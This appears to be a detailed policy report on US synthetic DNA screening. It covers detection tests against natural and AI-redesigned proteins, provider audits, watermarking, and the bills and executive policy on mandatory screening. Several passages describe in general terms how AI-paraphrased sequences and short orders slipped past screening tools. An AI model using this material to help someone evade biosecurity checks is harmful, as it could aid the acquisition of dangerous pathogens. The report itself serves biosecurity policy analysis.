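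Gronvall's point about other methods is harder to answer, because no DNA supplier sees work that begins with an organism already in the laboratory. She still considered screening necessary, but she also wanted the government to put more resources into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences, because these would help against both natural and deliberate pandemics.

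## How well does screening detect dangerous orders, including AI-designed ones?

The best screening software finds nearly all the dangerous natural sequences researchers have tested it on. With updates reported in 2025, it also finds most of the sequences that researchers had redesigned with AI. But in an October 2023 test of industry practice, 36 of 38 providers shipped genetic material they should have withheld.

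### Natural sequences

NIST wanted a set of sequences that any competent screening tool should classify correctly. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes a trial with 999 fragments of 200 nucleotides each. Half came from disease-related genes in regulated bacteria and viruses, and half from organisms not known to cause disease. Six tools classified the fragments without access to NIST's answers.

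Each of the six tools found at least 95% of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97% of the whole set correctly. All six matched NIST's classification on about 92% of the fragments, and a majority vote among them would have classified every fragment correctly. Forty-three dangerous fragments, most of them bacterial, were each missed by one or two tools. About half of the false alarms involved a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has dangerous relatives.

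NIST chose clear cases for the trial, leaving out the poorly understood genes on which tools' results differ most. The trial also included no AI designs. It could therefore identify inadequate tools, but a high score shows only that a tool can do basic screening.

### Why software can miss a redesigned protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Quite different chains can fold into similar shapes, so an AI design tool can propose a version of a protein that shares little of the original sequence but might still do the same job. Screening software that looks for resemblance to known sequences may not recognize it. A plagiarism checker that looks only for copied phrases can miss a paraphrase in the same way, and Microsoft named its research on the subject the Paraphrase Project.

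*ADAPT* treats these paraphrased proteins as a different problem from exact copies and from wholly new designs. Tools can already reliably recognize exact copies of viral sequences unless they are very short. A wholly new design might cause harm in a way nobody has seen before, so comparing it with known threats would not help.

### The *Science* study

In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study. The researchers used AI to generate about 76,000 versions of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The researchers then ran these versions through four screening tools of the kind providers use to check orders.

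The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. The tools' developers updated the software during the project. *ADAPT* reports detection rates for the designs that computer predictions rated most likely to work. The weakest tool's rate rose from 31% to 99%, and two others' rates rose from just over 80% to 97% or 98%. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study, reports an average of 97% across the tools after the updates.

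Much of the weakness was therefore fixable without a new screening method. But the developers improved their tools while working on this problem, so the tools may score lower against designs from a newer AI model.

The team did not make any of the proteins, a limitation that Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, raised in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The team had only computer predictions of whether a design would keep its function, so some of the designs that the tools missed may not have worked. The original 31% score therefore does not mean that 69% of working toxins would have got through.

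NIST scientists and their partners studied part of this question in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*). Their results suggest that the AI tools they tested may not be good enough to design a protein that both keeps its function and escapes the updated screening software. This is reassuring, but the work took a lot of time, skill and money, so researchers may struggle to repeat it for every new design model.

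Integrated DNA Technologies, a provider that took part in the *Science* study, concluded that the industry must keep testing its tools against new designs. An expert comment collected by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, called it a significant challenge to predict which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous.

### Short orders

In June 2026, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his co-authors published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026). They tested whether the updated tools could still recognize a redesigned protein from only a piece of its sequence, using 5,505 sequences for harmful proteins and 1,036 for harmless ones. The pieces were 200 nucleotides or shorter.

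Two of the four tools screened pieces of around 50 nucleotides about as well as full-length sequences. The third missed too many dangerous pieces, and the fourth raised too many false alarms. Newer versions of the last two did better.

The team scored the tools with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts both kinds of mistake:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

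TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that a tool classifies correctly. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of dangerous sequences it misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.

At 50 nucleotides, the tools' scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that misclassifies 10% of each group would score 0.8, and one that misclassifies 25% of each would score 0.5. The real test had many more dangerous sequences than harmless ones, so its scores do not convert exactly to these error rates, but the choice of tool clearly matters.

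The follow-up included only designs that at least three of the four tools had caught in the earlier study. It measured how well the tools detect such designs in shorter orders, so it cannot show how many AI designs would escape detection altogether. Within that limit, it suggests that the 50-nucleotide minimum in the November 2026 policy is practical for AI-redesigned proteins as well as natural ones.

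Orders shorter than the screening minimum are still a gap. The specialists who spoke to Cerles and colleagues accepted a minimum of 50 nucleotides partly because they thought it was very difficult to build long sequences from much shorter pieces. That judgement may already be out of date. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, wrote that because of new laboratory techniques, screening only gene-length orders was no longer enough. They now support screening ever shorter pieces.

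Lowering the minimum would create problems because one short match is weak evidence of bad intent. The customer may have an innocent explanation that the provider cannot easily verify. Some of the specialists suggested concentrating on large sets of short pieces. Another suggestion was to refuse short orders that are flagged and report only longer ones to law enforcement. This would reduce investigators' work, but some legitimate researchers would have their orders refused without a chance to explain.

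### Tests of real companies

Even good screening software does not help if a company does not use it or if staff approve an order they should refuse. Placing real orders tests the whole process.

*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that 36 providers shipped genetic material from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, including 12 of the 13 International Gene Synthesis Consortium members in the test. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt wrote that the material was surprisingly easy to obtain, even from companies that check orders for hazards.

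The researchers said their results described screening practices in October 2023, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The test therefore predates the 2024 framework and the software updates in the *Science* study. It is good evidence that voluntary screening was unreliable, but weaker evidence of how providers perform now.

The methodology of a 2025 study of providers was "hotly debated", according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP adds that several unpublished studies involving industry and government supported the general finding that screening was inadequate, but outsiders cannot check those studies.

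EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* announced an independent testing programme for 2024 and 2025. EBRC planned to test screening with several kinds of customer and sequence, and to brief interested groups from an anonymized report. Anonymity makes it easier to share lessons without exposing companies with weak screening, but laboratories could not use the report to choose a supplier.

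Some providers acknowledge that the system is inadequate. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, a writer from a DNA company called for national standards, oversight and "real consequences" for companies that ignore them. The article was not a direct reply to the MIT test.

Many other companies may not screen at all. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that only 15% of synthetic DNA providers worldwide check orders for sequences of concern. Zakaria and colleagues report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. The few companies that screen include some of the largest, so the share of orders screened is probably higher than the share of companies that screen.

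IFP concludes that governments should first get more companies to screen orders. While so many providers do not screen, an attacker has little need for AI to get past the software. Better algorithms will matter more once most companies screen.

### Why one agreed measure matters

Without a common test, a buyer cannot compare two screening tools, and an official cannot tell whether a provider has met a legal standard. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* recommends a government benchmark for both purposes. It explains that existing databases of organisms cannot serve as the benchmark because they contain many wrongly or ambiguously labelled sequences.

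Industry began work on a test for screening tools before the government required one. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a prototype that tool developers and DNA companies built between March and September 2023.

NIST's test will matter much more under the November 2026 policy, because only a screener that NIST has verified will count. If NIST tested only natural sequences of 200 nucleotides, a tool could pass and still do badly against short or AI-designed ones. Wittmann and colleagues warn that a tool may perform well against traditional threats but less well against heavily engineered ones. *ADAPT* proposes adding both AI-designed and harmless sequences to NIST's set. Without harmless sequences, a tool could pass by flagging every order.

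NIST will also have to decide how much of the test to publish. Developers could tune their tools to a public test, and examples of missed sequences could help an attacker. For this reason, researchers have to request access to the data behind the follow-up study. But companies and independent scientists cannot easily challenge a mistake in a secret test.

Screening needs repeated testing because AI models improve and companies change their software. *Practical Questions* reports that the industry consortium audited its members' screening only when they joined, and recommends regular audits. The continuing tests that the new policy assigns to NIST could fill this gap if the agency has the money to run them.

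### Predicting what a sequence does

A more ambitious approach is to predict whether a sequence could do harm, regardless of what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for this. Its 21 authors include scientists from NIST, CAISI, Microsoft and the DNA industry.

They argue that prediction is possible because working proteins are rare and follow common physical rules. Even for a task as simple as binding to a particular target, fewer than one in 10^11 possible sequences may work. An AI model that learned these rules might recognize a dangerous protein with an unfamiliar sequence.

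Predicting everything a protein might do is still too hard, so Abel and colleagues propose starting with models that try to rule out one specific harmful function. If a model could not do so, a person would review the order. The first models would look for toxins, which scientists understand relatively well. Later ones would cover the proteins that viruses use to enter cells.

Using many narrow models could produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 50 models, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless orders. If their mistakes are independent, about 4.9% of harmless orders (1 − 0.999^50) will be flagged by at least one model. A provider with 5,000 harmless orders a day would have to review about 240 of them. Abel and colleagues expect that developers will eventually need more general models, partly for this reason.

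Researchers also lack data on proteins that do not occur in nature, and some of the data they need would be dangerous to publish. Short orders are a further problem because Wittmann and colleagues do not know whether 50 nucleotides contain enough information to predict the function of a heavily redesigned protein. They report that no function-based system is ready for everyday use.

*ADAPT* proposes spending $65 million to $80 million over five years to define dangerous functions and develop tools to detect them. Fast checks would screen every order, and slower models would examine only those left unresolved. The programme would not directly detect a completely new way of causing harm. It also could not finish before the US policy takes full effect in October 2027, so the first verified screeners will probably depend mainly on similarity to known sequences.

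Wittmann and colleagues judge that current AI models are largely incapable of producing working proteins different enough from natural ones to make today's screening tools ineffective. There may therefore be some time to develop better ones.

### Sharing order data

A customer's identity and other orders may help reveal a dangerous order when the sequence is too short to show much. A single provider has only some of this information, which is why the AI Action Plan proposes sharing information about suspicious customers.

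Abel and colleagues suggest a more limited exchange, in which providers report anonymized patterns in the sequences their software flags. Developers could use the reports to improve their tools. This would reveal less about customers, but no one could tell from anonymous data whether the same person placed two suspicious orders. A system that links orders has to recognize the customer, so it needs stronger privacy protection.

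*ADAPT* describes one way to protect unpublished designs. A provider would convert each sequence into a numerical summary and send only the summary to a central screening service. The conversion loses information, so screening the summary would probably be less accurate than screening the full sequence. Any such network would also have no data on orders placed with companies outside it.

### Watermarking AI designs

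In September 2026, NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* described SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind system that puts a hidden watermark into a protein as an AI model designs it. The watermark is a pattern of amino acid choices that do not affect the protein's intended function. A provider with the right key can check whether the watermark is present and matches the information the customer gave.

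The provider would know from the watermark that the design came from a tool with safeguards against misuse, and is therefore likely to be safe. This could save time on legitimate orders, because providers increasingly receive AI-designed sequences whose safety they cannot confirm.

A missing watermark would prove very little, because natural proteins and designs from most other AI tools do not have one. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* cites an investigation that classed 13 biological AI tools as high-risk, eight of them open-source. A developer cannot easily make everyone with a copy of an open-source tool add a watermark. NTI acknowledges that a watermark alone does not prevent misuse, and presents SynthID Bio, still a proof of concept, as an addition to ordinary screening.

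### Other routes to a pathogen

Even perfect screening would leave other ways to get a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall objected to the 2026 policy on the grounds that scientists can alter an organism without ordering synthetic DNA. Cerles and colleagues add that screening guidance has not traditionally covered collections that distribute ready-made genetic material, or exchanges between university laboratories.

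IFP replies that synthetic DNA is still the best place to intervene. IFP and its research partners assessed more than 200 alternatives, from pipettes to laboratory safety cabinets, and found none as promising. IFP argues that almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and that a DNA order reveals much more about a buyer's intentions than the purchase of ordinary equipment does.

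IFP argues that screening can help without stopping every dangerous order. It may deter some people from trying, and its records may help investigators find those who try anyway. IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden device that lets police track stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so thefts fell sharply in cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2% of cars were equipped.

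The comparison with car theft is limited because a city can tolerate some thefts, but a single successful biological attack could be a catastrophe. In IFP's model, screening also has almost no benefit when only a few providers do it. The benefit rises quickly once more than 50% to 60% of them screen, and IFP's target is over 80% by 2030. The model's assumptions about how attackers behave are hard to check. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so there is no record from which to measure deterrence.

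Deterrence also depends on attackers not knowing which companies screen, so IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do. But the November 2026 policy requires a public list so that laboratories know where they may buy. This list may weaken deterrence as long as unlisted companies can sell to other customers without screening.

Screening can be worth its cost even if it doesn't cover every route. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, although such estimates depend heavily on how likely an attack is.

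Supporters of screening are now also working on some of the other routes. Monrad and colleagues announced a Sentinel Bio programme on contract research companies, automated laboratories, ready-made genetic material and live pathogens. They remain optimistic about screening, but accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped and say they would then give it lower priority.

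## Who supports mandatory screening, and why do the rules still stop at federal funding?

A company that sells synthetic DNA only to privately funded customers in the United States has no general legal duty to screen their orders. The November 2026 policy does not change this, because it works through the terms of federal life-sciences funding. Large DNA companies, the heads of leading AI companies and senators from both parties support a rule that would cover every seller, but Congress has not passed one.

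### What a president can require

Conditions that agencies attach to research funding bind only those who accept the money. To bind anyone else, the government needs a law or regulations that a law authorizes.

A few existing laws apply to every seller. Under the select agent rules, a company needs authorization to make or transfer DNA that codes for certain toxins or can directly produce certain viruses. Export rules restrict some shipments abroad. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2004 law that made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. These laws punish a company for supplying particular material to the wrong person. None requires it to check its orders, although a company that never checks is more likely to break them.

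An agency could try to apply these powers more broadly, but they concern specific organisms and toxins, so they would be a weak basis for requiring checks on every customer or screening for harmful sequences from unlisted organisms. Trump's May 2025 order on biological research asked officials to identify any "gaps in authorities" and draft a legislative proposal to fill them.

### The missing strategy

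The legislative proposal was supposed to accompany a strategy for research without federal funding. The Congressional Research Service noted that earlier policies had not covered such research. The order gave OSTP 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and implement the strategy. The strategy had to limit and track dangerous gain-of-function research in private laboratories, and include steps towards "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" DNA screening there.

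Epstein and colleagues reported that the strategy had not appeared by June 2026, and there has been no public sign of it since. The legislative proposal was to go to the president, so officials may have written one without publishing it. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research is not a substitute, because it carries out a different section of the order, according to NIH's announcement.

The November screening policy's only provision for private customers is that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI points out that the text doesn't explain how agencies would do this or enforce it. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to take on the cost.

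### How much falls outside federal funding?

Several estimates are in circulation, and they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Research on human pathogens in the United States that has no federal funding | Cerles and colleagues |
| 25% | All US life-sciences research that has no federal funding | Mehta and Hopkins |
| 20% | Orders for synthetic DNA that nobody screens | Hovde and colleagues |

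The two 25% figures probably do not confirm each other, because Mehta and Hopkins attribute theirs (stated as 75% federally funded) to Rocco Casagrande, one of Cerles's co-authors.

None of the estimates measures the share of synthetic DNA that goes to customers without federal money. That share could be well above 25%, because drug companies are among the largest buyers. Many of these customers already buy from companies that screen voluntarily, so the share of unscreened orders should be smaller than the share the policy does not cover.

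Counts of research projects also leave out people seeking DNA for a weapon, whom screening is mainly meant to stop. Such a person would need only one seller that did not screen orders.

### The bills in Congress

Congress can regulate sellers directly under its constitutional power over interstate and foreign commerce. Since 2023, members have introduced several similarly named bills on DNA screening.

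| Bill | Number and year | Sponsors | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act | S. 2356 (2023) | John Hickenlooper (Democrat), Ted Budd (Republican) | Screening requirements and guidance for providers | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act | H.R. 4702 and S. 2400 (2023) | Anna Eshoo and Ed Markey (both Democrats) | Mandatory screening, with federal agencies buying only from verified providers | Lapsed in January 2025 |
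| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | H.R. 3029 (2025) | Andrea Salinas (Democrat), Rich McCormick (Republican) | Voluntary standards from NIST | Passed the House; in a Senate committee |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | S. 3741 (2026) | Tom Cotton (Republican), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Mandatory screening by companies that sell to US customers | In a Senate committee |
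| A bill "to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis" | H.R. 10197 (2026) | Members of both parties | The House counterpart to S. 3741 | In a House committee |

The Hickenlooper–Budd bill came closest to passing in the last Congress. According to Franz's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (2026), the Senate included it in its 2023 pandemic preparedness package. Mehta and Hopkins nevertheless call S. 3741 the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening, which implies that they thought the earlier bill did less.

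H.R. 3029, the bill that has advanced furthest in the present Congress, would not require anyone to screen. The House took it up on 20 July 2026 under a fast procedure for bills with wide support, and the Senate received it the next day, according to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026). The House Science Committee's summary, *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, describes the bill's approach as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The bill would authorize $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money, but the bill could ease the worry that NIST cannot afford its work under the November policy.

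Members introduced H.R. 10197, the newest of the bills, on 31 August, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to another tracking page, PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI thinks it and S. 3741 each have strengths, and wants their sponsors to combine them.

### What S. 3741 would require

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for companies that make and sell synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and for companies that sell synthesis machines to them. The rules would apply regardless of the customer's funding source or the seller's location.

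The definition does not clearly cover companies that resell DNA made by someone else, although it does cover resellers of machines. It would also exempt American companies that sell only to foreign customers. NTI wants the final law to cover both kinds of company.

The bill would require covered companies to screen orders against a Commerce Department list of sequences of concern and verify who their customers are. Companies would also need a way to submit information about possible sequences of concern to a shared system that could detect related orders placed with different companies and would have to protect customers' privacy. The bill sets no minimum length for orders that must be screened, leaving that choice to Commerce. The department would have to review its rules at least every two years.

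Commerce would audit companies and test them at random intervals by acting as an adversary. A company that failed would get a grace period to correct the problem, after which it could lose its certification. The Attorney General could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000. These penalties would apply to the seller, whereas the most serious penalties in the November policy apply to the laboratory that buys.

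The bill also contains a funding condition that would cover anyone who receives federal money for any purpose, which is broader than the AI Action Plan's recommendation on scientific research.

If Congress passed the bill as written, a provider could need approval from both Commerce and HHS unless Congress or the agencies merged the two systems. The bill replaces earlier federal guidance only where that guidance is voluntary. The November policy, issued nine months after Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the bill, is binding on federal grantees and has its own list of approved suppliers.

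### Weapons, China and COVID-19

Screening survived the change of president that ended many other parts of Biden's AI policy. One explanation is that both parties worry about biological weapons. Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026) notes that Cotton and Klobuchar each hold their party's third-ranking position in the Senate. In April 2024, five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress signed a letter urging the White House to act on screening, according to a brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

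Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. Their count includes letters, reports and a press release, so it is better evidence of attention than of support. They also note that American intelligence assessments have openly stated since 2021 that North Korea has made biological agents. Those assessments help explain a general fear of biological weapons, but screening is more relevant to individuals and small groups, because a government with its own weapons programme does not need to buy DNA from an American company.

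Rivalry with China gives some politicians another reason to support screening. The first finding in S. 3741 is that the United States risks losing its lead in biotechnology to foreign adversaries. Idaho Business Review reports that the House committee on China wrote to the FBI and the director of national intelligence about GenScript, a large DNA provider. GenScript helped found the industry's screening consortium in 2009, so a refusal to screen is unlikely to be the committee's main worry. But the rivalry lets supporters present new regulation as help for American industry, which makes it easier for Republicans to back.

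Anger over the origins of COVID-19 explains less. It clearly influenced the May 2025 order, which cites the pandemic as a warning about risky research. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said such research "might leak out by accident" (Reason, 2025). But checks on DNA customers would do little to prevent accidents in the laboratories of trained virologists. The White House also began reviewing its screening guidance in 2018, before the pandemic.

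The bills suggest the same thing. S. 3741 does not mention COVID-19 or gain-of-function research. By contrast, the *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025* (2025), named after Trump's order, was introduced in the U.S. House with only two sponsors, both Republicans. COVID-19 probably explains why Trump issued an order on biological research to which officials could attach screening, but it does not explain why Democrats also supported screening or why the idea was popular enough to attach.

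### What DNA companies want

Large providers already pay for screening and want a rule that stops competitors from undercutting them by skipping it. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed S. 3741, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). So did Aclid, which sells screening services and would gain customers from a mandate.

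The industry's interest in regulation predates both presidents' policies. In 2006, seven companies formed a consortium, partly to lobby for clear rules before anything went wrong. Epstein and colleagues trace this to the 2004 smallpox law, which applies to any virus with more than 85% of smallpox's gene sequence. That definition arguably includes the harmless virus used in the smallpox vaccine, so providers feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious crime, and they wanted to help write the next law.

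Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA providers and scientists who buy from them, and nearly all said the biggest burden of screening was not knowing how much screening was enough. Providers could not tell whether they were spending more than their competitors. Scientists did not know which orders a company would flag or what paperwork would satisfy it. Although the interviewers support a mandate, the complaint is plausible because developers of screening software also disagree about what counts as dangerous.

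Large companies usually oppose new duties on their industry, but here they are asking for the rule, which explains why there is no strong lobby against screening. Their support does not explain why the government became interested, since many of them had held the same view for years without getting a law.

### AI companies and the open letter

On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Its 69 signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2026), a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organized the letter.

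*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026) describes the evidence on AI and current biological threats as "genuinely mixed". Its signatories argue that AI is improving so quickly that a lack of knowledge may soon stop fewer people from making a weapon. They also say the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, because scientists were making it decades ago.

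The letter puts unusual emphasis on records, which the Institute for Progress also values as a deterrent and an aid to investigators. On this point the signatories asked for more than S. 3741, the bill then before the Senate. The bill does not explicitly require companies to keep records, although Commerce would find it hard to audit them otherwise.

Sceptics could see the letter as self-interested because screening puts the work on DNA companies and the letter proposes no new limits on AI models. The Trump administration has likewise set binding rules for laboratories that buy DNA, while testing is voluntary for companies that build AI.

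Biden adopted screening in 2023 and Trump in May 2025, long before the AI chief executives signed the letter, so the timing does not support the idea that their companies were behind the policy. GEN also reports that the supporters included AI sceptics and safety organizations, many of which want stricter rules for AI too. A signature is evidence that a company wants DNA screening, but not that it prefers screening to rules on its own models. None of the leading AI companies had objected in principle to Biden's reporting duty. The companies' support probably matters more to whether a law passes than to the two presidents' earlier decisions.

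Politicians have quite different reasons for wanting mandatory screening, but its low cost makes it easier to support. Providers can use free screening software, such as SecureDNA or the Common Mechanism from the nonprofit IBBIS. The largest companies would have to change little, and the government would not need a new agency.

### Doubts about a mandate

Some researchers think screening requirements are "largely performative". According to Epstein and colleagues, they argue that universities with federal grants already supervise research on dangerous organisms. This is a reasonable objection to adding more checks on those universities, but a much weaker objection to a rule for all sellers, because customers with no institution have no such supervision.

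A more common worry is regulatory capture, in which large companies shape a rule to keep out smaller ones. About four companies control much of the market for bulk DNA: Integrated DNA Technologies, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher. Mehta and Hopkins treat capture as a real risk because large companies can comply more easily than small ones.

Hovde and colleagues are largely unpersuaded by the worry that screening would keep new companies out of the market. They argue that the cost of manufacturing at scale is a far bigger barrier to entering the bulk market. Smaller companies tend to make long or difficult sequences at higher prices, so screening is a small part of their costs. Start-ups also often work closely with each customer, and could document those relationships instead of building an automated system.

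The last point depends on rules that nobody has written. S. 3741 would offer companies technical help and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks, but it has no separate standard for small firms. A $750,000 penalty that would barely affect a large provider could close a start-up. Hovde and colleagues suggest that screening may be more cost-effective in the United States than in Britain because big American companies can spread fixed costs over more orders. This is good for the national total, but critics worry about the same advantage of size. The outside screening services that Mehta and Hopkins want to expand could reduce that advantage.

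Critics also fear that business will move abroad. A provider could not escape S. 3741 by relocating, because it applies to sales to American customers wherever the seller is. Franz argues that the bill would therefore protect careful American companies from cheaper foreign competitors. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology companies increasingly send low-cost bulk orders to China, where only one company had attested to following the 2024 framework.

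The size of the American market affects how much pressure this would create. Franz puts the US share of the world market at 55%. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers make 30% to 40% of purchases and North American customers 40% to 55%, so Franz's figure may be for the whole continent. Even a 30% share is enough to make most large foreign providers want to comply.

Enforcement would be harder against a small foreign seller with no American assets, because the Attorney General might win a case and never collect the money. The bill gives customs officials no role in stopping shipments. Berman warns more generally that countries without rules can become havens, and favours an international agreement. The European Union is considering a law that may close part of the gap by requiring every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA there to carry out screening, with fines of up to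 5% of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

Other critics think a screening law would be too narrow. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), Sam Weiss Evans argues that the government keeps adding single fixes to a system divided among dozens of agencies. He wants one agency to be responsible for biological security and believes it could have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades, though that estimate can't be tested. S. 3741 is partly in line with his criticism, since it calls screening a "stopgap" and would order a review of whether to combine the agencies' powers.

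### Why there is still no law

The main obstacle seems to be Congress. Mehta and Hopkins note that it has been passing very few laws, and that disputes between parties and committees can stop even bipartisan bills. Several committees have jurisdiction over screening. H.R. 3029 went through the House Science Committee, while H.R. 10197 is with Energy and Commerce. Members can also vote for voluntary standards, as the House did in July, and avoid a harder decision about regulation.

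Executive action may also have made a law seem less urgent, though supporters of legislation consider such action an unreliable substitute. Weathers argued in 2025 that companies will invest less in screening if each new administration might change the rules, and that Congress should therefore write the funding requirement into law.

The open letter's signatories wanted Congress to act in its current session, which now looks very unlikely. In September, members of the House biotechnology caucus said they would not push new legislation before the end of the year, according to Legis1, a legislative news site. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress.

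States can act before the federal government does, because they can regulate companies that do business within their borders. A 2022 California law covers purchasing by the state's public universities, and legislators in California and New York have since proposed wider requirements. The letter's signatories encouraged states to act, provided that they follow existing federal and industry guidelines. Companies are wary of state regulation. When Maryland considered certifying DNA providers in 2021, the Maryland Tech Council, an industry group, objected that the subject needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. If several states pass different rules, providers will have a stronger reason to press Congress for a single national standard.
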